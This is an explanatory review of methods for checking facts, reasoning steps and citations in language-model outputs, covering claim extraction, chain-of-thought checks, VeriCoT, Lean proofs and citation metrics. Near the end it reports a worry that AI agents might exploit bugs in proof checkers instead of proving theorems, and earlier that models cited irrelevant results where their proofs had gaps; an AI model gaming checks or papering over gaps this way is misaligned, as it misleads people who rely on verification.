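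A splitter makes a worse mistake when it changes what the text says. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a splitter that writes "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949" when the original text says something else. The new claim is accurate and passes the check, so the score does not count the error in the original.

Current models seem to rarely misreport a text when they split it into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misreported the text and 13 that made no sense without their context. Claimify, the method introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), does about as well, with 99% of its claims following from the text. It also identifies sentences that remain ambiguous in context, where other splitters would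 pick one reading.

Missing claims are a bigger problem than invented ones. The human review in *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster program in the style of VeriScore, found no invented claims, but claims were missing in about 29% of the cases examined. In half of those, the program had taken claims only from the last few sentences. If the false statements come earlier, the score will be too high, even though the list of extracted claims looks fine.

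Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, therefore measure soundness and completeness separately. Soundness is the share of extracted claims that follow from the original text, and completeness is whether the claims together cover everything in it. They also tested whether splitting a text into claims helps a model judge it against a supplied source. When they told four reasoning models to split the text, find evidence for each part and then combine the verdicts, average accuracy rose by 3.76 percentage points. Models without reasoning training gained about half as much, and they got slightly worse on summaries; splitting is an extra task that a weak model can get wrong.

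### How well do the scores match human judgement?

The most favourable results come from comparing scores for whole texts. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared their scores with human ones for 157 of the old ChatGPT biographies and found a correlation of 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the checking model. The scores were off by about 8 percentage points on average. But a checker that wrongly approves one claim and wrongly rejects another in the same text still gets the right score, and it would be no use to someone who wants to know which claim to correct. The biographies are also of people with Wikipedia pages, who are an easy subject.

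Wang and colleagues compared verdicts on single sentences instead. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported sentences that the program approves and the share of other sentences that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. With GPT-4o-mini as the checking model, the averages over three benchmarks were 53.5% for SAFE, 59.1% for FastFact, 64.5% for VeriScore and 64.8% for their own method, ElementCheck. ElementCheck with a larger model had the best average, 70.4%.

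Telling a false claim from an undecided one was harder still. On 2,468 sentences that three of the methods had all judged, balanced accuracy over the three verdicts ranged from 48% to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. Doubling the number of search results made ElementCheck slightly worse, but rewriting the doubtful parts of a sentence as new claims and searching again raised its balanced accuracy from 55% to 70%. Most of the gain came from unsupported sentences, where its rejection rate rose from 16% to 52%.

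Long research reports are harder to check because the evidence for a claim may be spread over several papers. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of such claims, on which SAFE, VeriScore and two similar programs scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. They report that about 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that approved every claim would have scored at least as well. Their own checker, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them, scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5.

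Human labels were not reliable either. The researchers recruited specialists who had published in the relevant fields and hid 143 claims with known answers among those to be checked. The researchers had altered 120 of these claims to make them false. Working alone, the specialists labeled 60.8% of the 143 correctly. They made about 56 mistakes, and since only 23 of the claims were true, at least 33 of those mistakes must have been false claims they accepted. The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of successive AI checkers, changing a label only if the checker made the better case, and after three rounds their accuracy reached 90.9%.

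The new checker's high score is harder to interpret because versions of the same checker supplied the verdicts that specialists reviewed in the last two rounds. The final labels may therefore favour its judgements. Huang and colleagues recognise this risk and plan further expert reviews. The checker also did well on two datasets whose labels it had not influenced, agreeing with 84.6% of the labels in a scientific dataset and 82% in a more general one. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and attributed most of them to faulty or ambiguous labels.

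Wilde and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.39 between experts judging whether claims in answers about news were true. The experts mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to read the claims. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and it isn't obvious what evidence would be enough for "most". A senior expert settled the disagreements, and the AI judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 against the final labels.

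They then used the judge on four models that were current in May 2026:

| Model | False claims, share of all claims | Claims per response | Responses with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85% | 13.9 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.07% | 11.5 | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.62% | 19.0 | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30% | 17.0 | 41.1% |

Both columns of percentages are based on the same verdicts, but "4% of claims are false" sounds far more reassuring than "two in five responses contain a false claim". The ranking also changes with the measure. Claude has the highest rate per claim and Grok the highest per response, partly because Grok makes more claims. For an explanation, the rate per response is often more useful, since one false premise can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

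Decimal places make the absolute rates look more certain than they are. The judge tended to reject claims that experts accepted, although a senior fact-checker found that many of these rejections were correct or at least defensible. The researchers built the test set so that a fifth of its claims were unsupported. Unsupported claims are much rarer in ordinary answers, so false alarms could make up a larger share of what the judge flags there. Other programs err in the opposite direction, so no single correction would work for all of them. In the review of VeriFastScore, 76% of the wrong verdicts were approvals of claims that should have failed.

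### False facts in a chain of thought

All of these tests examine finished answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to the reasoning before the answer, to find out whether wrong answers are more common when that reasoning contains false statements. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, most of which need only one fact. SimpleQA-Verified contains realistic questions, such as what year a chemist entered a hall of fame. EntityQuestions uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

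For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought and processed each one as follows:

1. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed the self-contained facts in the chain and left out plans and interpretations of the question.
2. Another pass removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. A third pass removed any statement that gave away the answer, whether the correct one or the one the model went on to give. Without this step, a chain that ended in a wrong answer could count as containing a false fact merely because it stated that answer.
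4. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each remaining fact separately with web search and labelled it correct, incorrect, unknown or impossible to understand alone.

A chain was "clean" if all its facts were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was incorrect. The researchers dropped chains that contained no facts or a fact the checker couldn't settle. However, they told the checker to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence at all, so some "hallucinated" chains may contain only true but obscure statements. They checked 20 verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. This is some evidence that the checker is accurate, but not strong evidence, because a checker that got one verdict in ten wrong would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

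On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the clean chains led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of the hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Differences between questions could explain much of this gap. A question about an obscure person will tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, even if neither affects the other. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated chains for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They excluded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong in both groups. They then plotted the success rate of each question's hallucinated chains against that of its clean chains and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be about 1. It was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

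If the line passes through zero, a slope of 0.84 means that a question answered correctly in 50% of clean chains is answered correctly in 42% of hallucinated ones. This difference is much smaller than the one in the pooled figures. It may still be an overestimate, because some of the success rates are calculated from as few as ten chains, and random error in the horizontal values pulls a fitted slope below 1 even when the true rates are equal.

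The within-question comparison rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but not differences between attempts. The model may start one attempt with a wrong approach that leads to both the false fact and the wrong answer. Attempts that end in a wrong answer may well also have longer chains. If each fact has a 5% chance of being false, a chain with three facts has a 14% chance of counting as hallucinated, and a chain with 15 facts has a 54% chance. Grouping existing chains can't rule out either explanation. That would take an experiment that replaces a true fact with a false one, leaves the rest of the chain unchanged and checks whether the answer changes.

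In a related experiment, the researchers switched off the model's reasoning and gave it the extracted facts. It answered better than when they gave it meaningless filler of similar length. Recalled facts therefore affect answers, which makes it plausible that false ones do harm, but the experiment did not compare true facts with false ones.

A false fact is a useful warning sign when one is choosing between answers, even if it didn't cause the wrong answer. In a simulation that kept only chains whose facts were all correct, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

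Chains of thought raise another counting problem because models often propose something false and then take it back. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a chain that places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself and gives the right answer. A checker that reads each claim alone will count the first statement as an error, though a reader of the whole chain would not. In the six open models Atmakuru and Goyal trained, about 25% to 55% of the reasoning sentences contained a factual error.

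Whether to count retracted claims depends on what the score is for. A user who wants to know what the model finally asserts can ignore them. A developer probably shouldn't. Atmakuru and Goyal found that training which rewarded correct final answers made the models more likely to pick the false facts from those chains in later multiple-choice tests. The effect was almost the same for retracted facts as for the others.

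### When the prompt settles the facts

Some tasks avoid most of these difficulties because the prompt contains every relevant fact. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, used the graph-colouring puzzles mentioned earlier, in which connected points must have different colours. The prompt lists every connection (edge), and the model has to colour the points with a few colours or say that this is impossible. In a second version, the points are people at a party who don't want to wear the same colour shirt as their friends. An edge is either on the list or not, so no claim about an edge is undecided.

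Researchers tested six reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 3 Mini Beta, on 500 graph-colouring puzzles with eight points and four colours. In most of the mistakes, the model said "impossible" when a valid colouring existed. The models often relied on edges that weren't in the prompt, and every model whose reasoning the researchers could read did this at least some of the time.

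They added the invented edges to the graph and checked whether "impossible" would then have been correct, to find out whether those edges could explain a wrong answer. As a smaller example, suppose there are four points and two colours, and the only edges join point 0 to point 1 and point 1 to point 2. A valid colouring makes 0 and 2 red and 1 blue, and point 3 can be either. If the model invents an edge between 0 and 2, the first three points form a triangle, which needs three colours, so "impossible" is correct for the altered graph. If the model instead invents an edge between 2 and 3, the puzzle still has a solution, so that edge doesn't justify the answer and something else must have gone wrong.

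The test therefore separates two errors that look identical in the final answer. In the first, the model makes a factual error by using a false premise, but its conclusion follows from that premise. In the second, the model also uses a false premise, but its conclusion doesn't follow even from that. If the list of invented edges is complete, the second model response contains a bad inference as well as a factual error.

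In the mathematical version, 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 wrong "impossible" answers would have been correct if the edges it invented had been real. The same was true of 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 16 in the version about friends. For Grok 3 Mini Beta, on its low reasoning setting, it was true of only 17 of 143 in the mathematical version. The other 126 were not necessarily caused by bad logic. The researchers searched for invented edges with hand-written programs and checked the results themselves, so they probably missed some. They also didn't look for real edges that the model had forgotten.

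Heyman and Zylberberg call a positive result "evidence (though not proof)" that the invented edges caused the mistake. The test compares only the edges with the final answer, so a model could invent an edge, reason badly from it and still give the answer that is correct for the altered graph. This is more likely when a graph already has so many edges that one more would often make it impossible to colour. The model may also not have used its written reasoning to reach the answer. This is a particular concern for Gemini because its chain of thought was hidden, and its 15 of 16 comes from explanations it gave alongside its answers.

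Without relying on the written reasoning, a further experiment tested whether invented edges cause mistakes. The models most often invented an edge between the two highest-numbered points, 6 and 7. The researchers made two sets of solvable puzzles with many edges. In the second set, the edge between 6 and 7 was also missing, and adding it would have made the puzzle impossible. Almost all the models made more mistakes on the second set, as expected if invented edges cause mistakes.

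This is better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the puzzles and measured only the answers. Another possible explanation is that the puzzles in the second set are harder. Adding an edge between 6 and 7 can make a puzzle impossible only if every valid colouring gives those two points the same colour, so these puzzles probably have fewer solutions. Renumbering the points would settle the question, because each puzzle would stay exactly as hard but the critical missing edge would fall between two points that the models rarely connect by mistake.

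## How can a gap between reasons and conclusion be detected?

To study the colouring puzzles, Heyman and Zylberberg treated an invented edge as real and asked whether the model's answer would then have been correct. We can test a step in any rationale the same way, by assuming that its premises P1 to Pk are all true and asking whether the conclusion C follows from them. If it doesn't, the step is an entailment error.

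A program could answer this question exactly for the puzzles because the prompt listed every edge. But most rationales are in ordinary prose, so the tester first has to decide which statements count as premises, which unstated premises to allow, and how strictly to interpret "follows".

### Choosing the premises

When checking a step, a tester can count as premises all earlier statements, only those the step cites, or only those a language model picks out as relevant. Counting all of them is lenient, since a step passes if support for it exists anywhere earlier in the text. Under strict logic, it also lets any step pass if two earlier statements contradict each other. A conclusion follows in strict logic if no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. No situation makes contradictory premises all true, so every conclusion follows from them. A tester who counts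 all earlier statements therefore has to exclude contradictory ones.

Unstated premises cause more trouble. Suppose a model writes that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, so Tokyo is Japan's largest city. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't follow from the first. The type of error depends on what the tester adds:

| Premise added | Does the conclusion follow? | Is the added premise true? | Verdict |
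|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Not applicable | Entailment error |
| Every country's capital is its largest city | Yes | No (Sydney is larger than Canberra) | Factual error |
| If Tokyo is Japan's capital, it is Japan's largest city | Yes | Yes, in formal logic | No error |

Adding the general rule makes the argument valid but introduces a false premise. The "if A then B" premise in the last row is true, because in formal logic such a statement is false only when A is true and B is false. But a tester could add a premise like this to any argument with a true conclusion, and one who was free to do so would never find a bad inference behind a correct answer. An added premise needs its own support, such as a passage in a source or general knowledge that people would accept without already knowing the conclusion.

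Refusing to add anything to the stated reasons isn't practical either. Even the mathematical proofs that people write are often incomplete and depend on tacit assumptions and on what the community already understands, as De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Outside formal logic, testers therefore usually apply the careful reader's looser standard of entailment.

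### Classifiers and judges

The method that needs the fewest resources is to use a classifier trained on natural language inference. The tester joins the premises into one text, and the classifier judges whether the step follows from it. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier systems that link many such judgements into an "entailment tree" running from the basic premises to the answer.

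Judging by the T5 model's scores on REVEAL, classifiers seem to do well when a conclusion restates its evidence and badly when it depends on combining several premises.

A general language model can also act as a judge, and recent ones are fairly accurate. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for competition problems. Thirteen expert graders, all former Mathematical Olympiad contestants or people who had nearly been selected, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time on a single attempt and 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human verdict on only 61.4% of the test set, which is lower than the score of about 64% it would have got by rejecting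 every proof, since 36% were correct.

Dekoninck and colleagues use the human agreement figure to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. If each grader errs independently with probability p, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5%. The true error rate may be higher. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and an error subtle enough for one person to miss is more likely to escape a second person too.

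Models have particular difficulty judging their own work. Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues compared were least accurate on proofs they had written themselves. o3, for example, judged correctly only 76.9% of its own proofs. Showing a model one step at a time may help. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), models wrote proofs in a simple formal language that a program could check. They often wrote inferences that they rejected when shown them alone.

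Judges also tend to fill gaps without reporting them. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 900 problems in which a model had to prove a conclusion from a set of facts and rules. In one problem, a rule states that two conditions, "operational" and "dispensers", together imply "controlled". One model's proof cited both conditions but left out the rule. The language-model judges accepted the step, although "controlled" does not follow from the two conditions without the rule.

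This verdict depends on which statements count as premises. The missing rule was in the problem, so a tester who counted the whole problem as premises would have accepted the step as well. Wu and colleagues count only what the step cites, which is reasonable when the task is to write out a proof. In an everyday explanation, that standard would penalise a writer for not repeating what the reader has just read.

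Judges also made the opposite mistake, rejecting steps that were valid. In another proof, a step combined three premises: either R or M is true, R rules out infection, and M rules out infection. It follows that there is no infection, but a judge rejected the step, apparently because it did too much at once.

Wu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in two roles. When it judged the steps itself, with a reference solution to consult, it matched human verdicts on 77.3% of them. When it only translated the steps into logical notation and a theorem-proving program called Prover9 checked them, the match rose to 98.8%. The comparison favours the second method because Wu and colleagues had generated the problems from Prover9 formulas, which made them easier to translate into logical notation than ordinary prose.

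### Translating each step and supplying what is missing

Feng and colleagues' system, VeriCoT, applies this method to chains of thought about law, medicine and everyday rules. It uses a solver called Z3, a program that searches for a situation in which a set of formulas are all true. To test whether premises entail a conclusion, VeriCoT can give Z3 the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no situation makes them all true, the conclusion follows.

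VeriCoT handles each step of the chain as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it fails after several attempts, VeriCoT labels the step "untranslatable".
2. Z3 checks whether the formula contradicts what the chain has already established. If so, the label is "contradiction".
3. Z3 checks whether the established statements entail the formula. If so, the step passes.
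4. If the statements neither entail nor contradict the formula, a language model looks for premises that would close the gap, in the question, in any documents and in common sense. It translates these too, and VeriCoT discards any that conflict with what is already established.
5. Z3 tests the step again with the new premises. If the step still doesn't follow, the label is "ungrounded".

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether a boy named Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. A document says that children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The chain of thought has four steps:

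- *Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.* VeriCoT has established nothing yet, so it looks for support and finds it in the question.
- *Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.* This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, because Z3 has no information about how ages work. VeriCoT adds a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.
- *A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.* The rule in the document covers everyone under 21, so it entails this narrower rule.
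- *Charlie qualifies.* This follows from the earlier steps, and VeriCoT adds nothing.

Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the second step had been "at most 15". By their own definitions, however, that step would be ungrounded, because the added premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and someone aged 14 would satisfy both limits. It would become a contradiction only with a further premise that sets a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one. The label can thus depend on which premises the language model supplies.

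A premise supplied to close a gap may be false. If a chain needed the premise that the sky is purple, Z3 would accept it like any other. VeriCoT can have a separate language-model judge check the premises. The judge compares a premise from a document with the text, and decides whether a common-sense premise is acceptable in context. The solver checks for entailment errors and the judge checks for false or unsupported premises, and a reader can see which check failed.

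In tests on three sets of questions, the judge found that 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to a document or question came from it. The judge accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises but considered only 77% to 81% of them necessary for the step. On questions about tax law, it rejected about one in six common-sense premises, and a valid derivation from such a premise gives little support to its conclusion.

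The next table gives the results for chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Chains that pass, no premises supplied | Chains that pass, premises supplied | Correct answers among chains that pass | Correct answers among chains that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of rules) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94% | 61% |
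| BioASQ (biomedical abstracts) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87% | 79% |

Almost no reasoning chains pass verification unless VeriCoT supplies extra premises, which shows how much ordinary reasoning leaves unstated. Even with those premises, most chains fail, usually because a step is ungrounded.

Feng and colleagues describe passing VeriCoT's check as a strong predictor of a correct answer, which holds for ProofWriter but not for the biomedical questions, where chains that failed were correct almost as often as chains that passed. On tax law, VeriCoT failed more than 80% of the chains with correct answers. Some of those chains must contain real gaps, and others are probably sound but could not be translated or completed by VeriCoT. The two kinds can't be told apart from these results, because Feng and colleagues compared the verdicts with the final answers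 and had no human labels for the steps.

They also gave the verdicts back to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. The pass rate of the revised chains was 8 to 15 percentage points higher, but answer accuracy fell slightly on ProofWriter and rose only slightly on the other two datasets.

### Flagging what is missing

By contrast, *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that helps people find errors in long reasoning traces and flags any step that depends on an unstated assumption.

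ReasonDiag first splits the trace into sentences and sets aside those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". A language model then identifies which earlier sentences each remaining sentence depends on. A fact-checking tool searches the web for evidence about the claims, and a language model translates the inferences into logic for the Z3 solver.

For example, a trace about how long ago the Hubble Space Telescope was launched gives the launch year as 1992 and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The search should catch the wrong date, since the launch was in 1990. The logic check should pass the subtraction, since it would be the right step if the date were correct.

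Ten annotators labelled the sentences in 13 traces, and 1,171 of those sentences could be checked. ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were errors. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of the sentences it flagged were errors. Chen and colleagues consider ReasonDiag's extra false alarms acceptable, because a user can dismiss a false alarm more quickly than search a long trace for a missed error. But about seven in ten of ReasonDiag's flags are wrong, so users may well stop taking them seriously.

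Some of the false alarms come from the system's design. Flagging every unstated assumption catches harmless omissions as well as bad inferences. The fact-checking half also flags a claim as a factual error when the search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence, so it treats unsupported claims as false. Chen and colleagues report a single score for both kinds of error, so it isn't clear how well the logic check works by itself. Some of the 16 people who tried the system wanted it to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence. VeriCoT makes a similar distinction with its labels "ungrounded" and "contradiction".

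### What translation can lose

A solver checks formulas, which may not mean the same as the sentences they were translated from. Suppose the rationale for "Ana will feel dizzy" is that she takes a certain drug and people who take it often feel dizzy. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "often" allows exceptions. But if the translator drops "often" and writes that everyone who takes the drug feels dizzy, the solver will find the argument valid.

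Translation can also make a good argument fail. If one sentence mentions doctors and the next mentions physicians, a translator may create two unrelated terms. The solver then cannot apply a rule about doctors to a physician.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the translated chain follows from the translated premises, not that either translation is right. Some sentences can't be expressed in the part of logic that the solver supports, and asking the model to revise its reasoning hardly reduced the rate of translation failures.

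The same problem arises with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses Lean to check single steps of ordinary written proofs. It counts a success as strong evidence only if the Lean statement concerns the same inference as the written step and expresses the same claim. A system that checks a related or easier claim may succeed without testing the written step.

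A failed Lean proof may reflect a problem with the translation into Lean rather than an entailment error in the original argument. *LeanPRM* (2026) sorts errors in proof steps into ten classes. Six are faults in the mathematics, such as a missing case or an unjustified assumption. The other four are failures of the formal version, such as relying on Lean's automatic tools to finish a step they can't complete.

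### Correct answers with invalid proofs

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of how often bad reasoning leads to correct answers. Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 competition problems with known answers and had people grade the proofs behind models' correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were about equally good at finding the answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%, which implies that nearly a third of o3's correct answers lacked a valid proof.

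The graders used a written version of the careful reader's standard. They accepted a proof if it had a small, easily corrected slip or skipped a step that needed little thought. They rejected a proof if it called a non-trivial step trivial, left out heavy algebra or generalised from a pattern without proving it. The models had instructions not to skip steps, so the graders assumed a model could not do any hard step it skipped. Some of o3's "invalid" proofs may therefore have had gaps that a good mathematician could fill.

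Others contained plainly bad inferences. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 correctly showed that a quantity X is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3, then concluded that X is at least 2. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so the premises do not imply this. If S were 6, for example, they would show only that X is at least 1. The conclusion happens to be true for the numbers in the problem, so checking the conclusion alone would not have revealed the error.

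A citation can also hide a gap. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem from the 2004 Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, often when the problem it was solving had nothing to do with geometry. The citations always appeared where the model seemed to have no way forward. Correcting the reference would not fix such a proof, because the inference would still be missing.

LogicGraph provides newer evidence, from models released in 2025. Every conclusion in it is provable, so a proof that reaches the conclusion has the right answer even if its steps are invalid. Wu and colleagues asked each model for as many different proofs as possible and checked them with Prover9. The share of valid proofs was 9.7% for GPT-5.1, 47.8% for the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asking for many proofs probably lowered these figures, since a model that runs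 out of valid ones may produce invalid ones.

Insufficient premises were among the most common errors. Suppose A and B together imply C, but a model concludes C from A alone. The step looks convincing because A is relevant and the rule is right, but B is missing. Wu and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B frequently made this error while reaching correct answers, though they don't give a rate. If the problem supplies B elsewhere, the writer can repair the step by adding it. Otherwise, that line of argument fails.

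Newer models write valid proofs often enough that *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) can compare them on other qualities, such as brevity and simplicity. It compares only correct proofs. To find these, a language model first checks the final answer, then checks that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact, which are the only premises allowed. On 200 solutions, this procedure was right 93.5% of the time, measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts after the researchers had resolved the disagreements by hand. That figure covers both checks. The check for gaps could be less accurate than 93.5%, because comparing final answers is easy and removes many bad proofs.

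### What a proof checker settles

Checking a proof in Lean requires much less judgement, because every step has to follow strictly from axioms, definitions and results that Lean has already checked, and the writer can't leave a premise unstated. Writing such proofs was still too hard for most models in mid-2025. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best openly available system for formal proofs solved under 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% in ordinary prose.

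By November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks that the proof passed:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it.
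- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several independent checking programs confirmed it.

The last check settles whether the derivation is valid, provided that the checking programs work. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs, including the small core of Lean that has to approve every proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. The remedy is to use several independently written checkers, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, and to prove mathematically that a checker is correct.

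No proof checker can confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0 is provable. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that Lean accepts but isn't the one they meant to prove.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) distinguishes three sources of such mismatches. The translator may misstate a clear claim, or the original may leave out a detail that the translator has to guess or fail to say what its author meant. Mathematicians refined the original wording of Paul Erdős's problem 978 after several attempts to formalise it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) looks for Lean statements whose answer differs from the written solution.

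Researchers now treat comparing meanings as a separate task. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if a Lean statement matches an informal claim, leaving the proof aside. This brings back the kind of judge that formal proof was supposed to replace, although the judge has to assess only one statement instead of a long argument.

A valid derivation may also be of little use as an explanation. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) notes that the checks establish the result but don't explain the proof, which came without a paper people could read. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. Readers of everyday explanations similarly need arguments they can understand, but even a readable argument that passes every check can mislead them.

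Everyday explanations also lack anything like Mathlib's vetted statements. VeriCoT translates every step and premise anew, and no expert reads the translations. But it lists the premises in plain language, so a reader who knows no logic can see that the argument about Charlie depends on a rule about ages and on a document that sets the limit at 21, and can decide whether to accept them.

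## How can a citation be checked against the claim it supports?

Every citation in an answer needs two checks, one that the source exists and one that it supports the statement beside it. For example, a solver can confirm that Charlie qualifies for benefits if the age limit is 21, but someone still has to find the cited document and see whether it sets that limit.

### What it takes for a source to support a statement

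Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined support in a way that much later work builds on. A source supports a statement if the statement is interpretable, meaning that a reader can tell what it asserts, and if it remains acceptable with "according to this source" in front of it.

Whether a statement can be interpreted depends on its context. "He was 25 years old" has no definite meaning on its own. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and an annotator checks that full statement against the source. The date of the statement matters too, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and true in 2021.

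Let P be the part of a source that the system points to. A statement s, read as of a given time, is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with whatever level of confidence the evaluator has chosen. Suppose P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album was released is attributable to P because a reader can work out his age from those dates, even though P doesn't mention it.

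This applies the careful reader's standard of entailment to a source and a statement, and unstated premises cause the same problem here as they do between reasoning steps. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. It supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three times are for the theatrical versions.

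The definition doesn't require the source to be right, so the page that wrongly gave the Washington Monument's height as 269 m still supports that figure. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Most evaluators score a whole answer with some version of two measures from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Citation recall is the share of sentences whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

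Let C be the set of passages that a sentence s cites, and let φ(premise, hypothesis) be 1 if an inference model judges that the premise entails the hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. Then:

- The recall of s is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c in C is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, c can't support the sentence alone, and the other citations support it without c.
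- The precision of c is 1 if the recall of s is 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences, and its citation precision is the average over its citations. Here is an invented answer of five sentences:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is 330 m tall. | A (gives the height) | 1 | A: 1 |
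| It is taller than the Washington Monument. | A; B (gives the monument's height) | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| It opened in 1889. | C (gives the date); D (gives only ticket prices) | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it in just over two years. | E (names the company but not the time) | 0 | E: 0 |
| Workers repaint it about every seven years. | None | 0 | No citation |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Neither page supports the second sentence alone, but removing either one would leave it unsupported, so both count toward precision.

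The rule for irrelevant citations can penalise good ones, as *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Suppose the second sentence also cited page F, which, like B, gives the monument's height. Removing either B or F would then leave the sentence's support unchanged, because the other page supplies the same fact. The rule therefore marks both as irrelevant, so adding a reliable source lowers precision to 3/7, or 43%.

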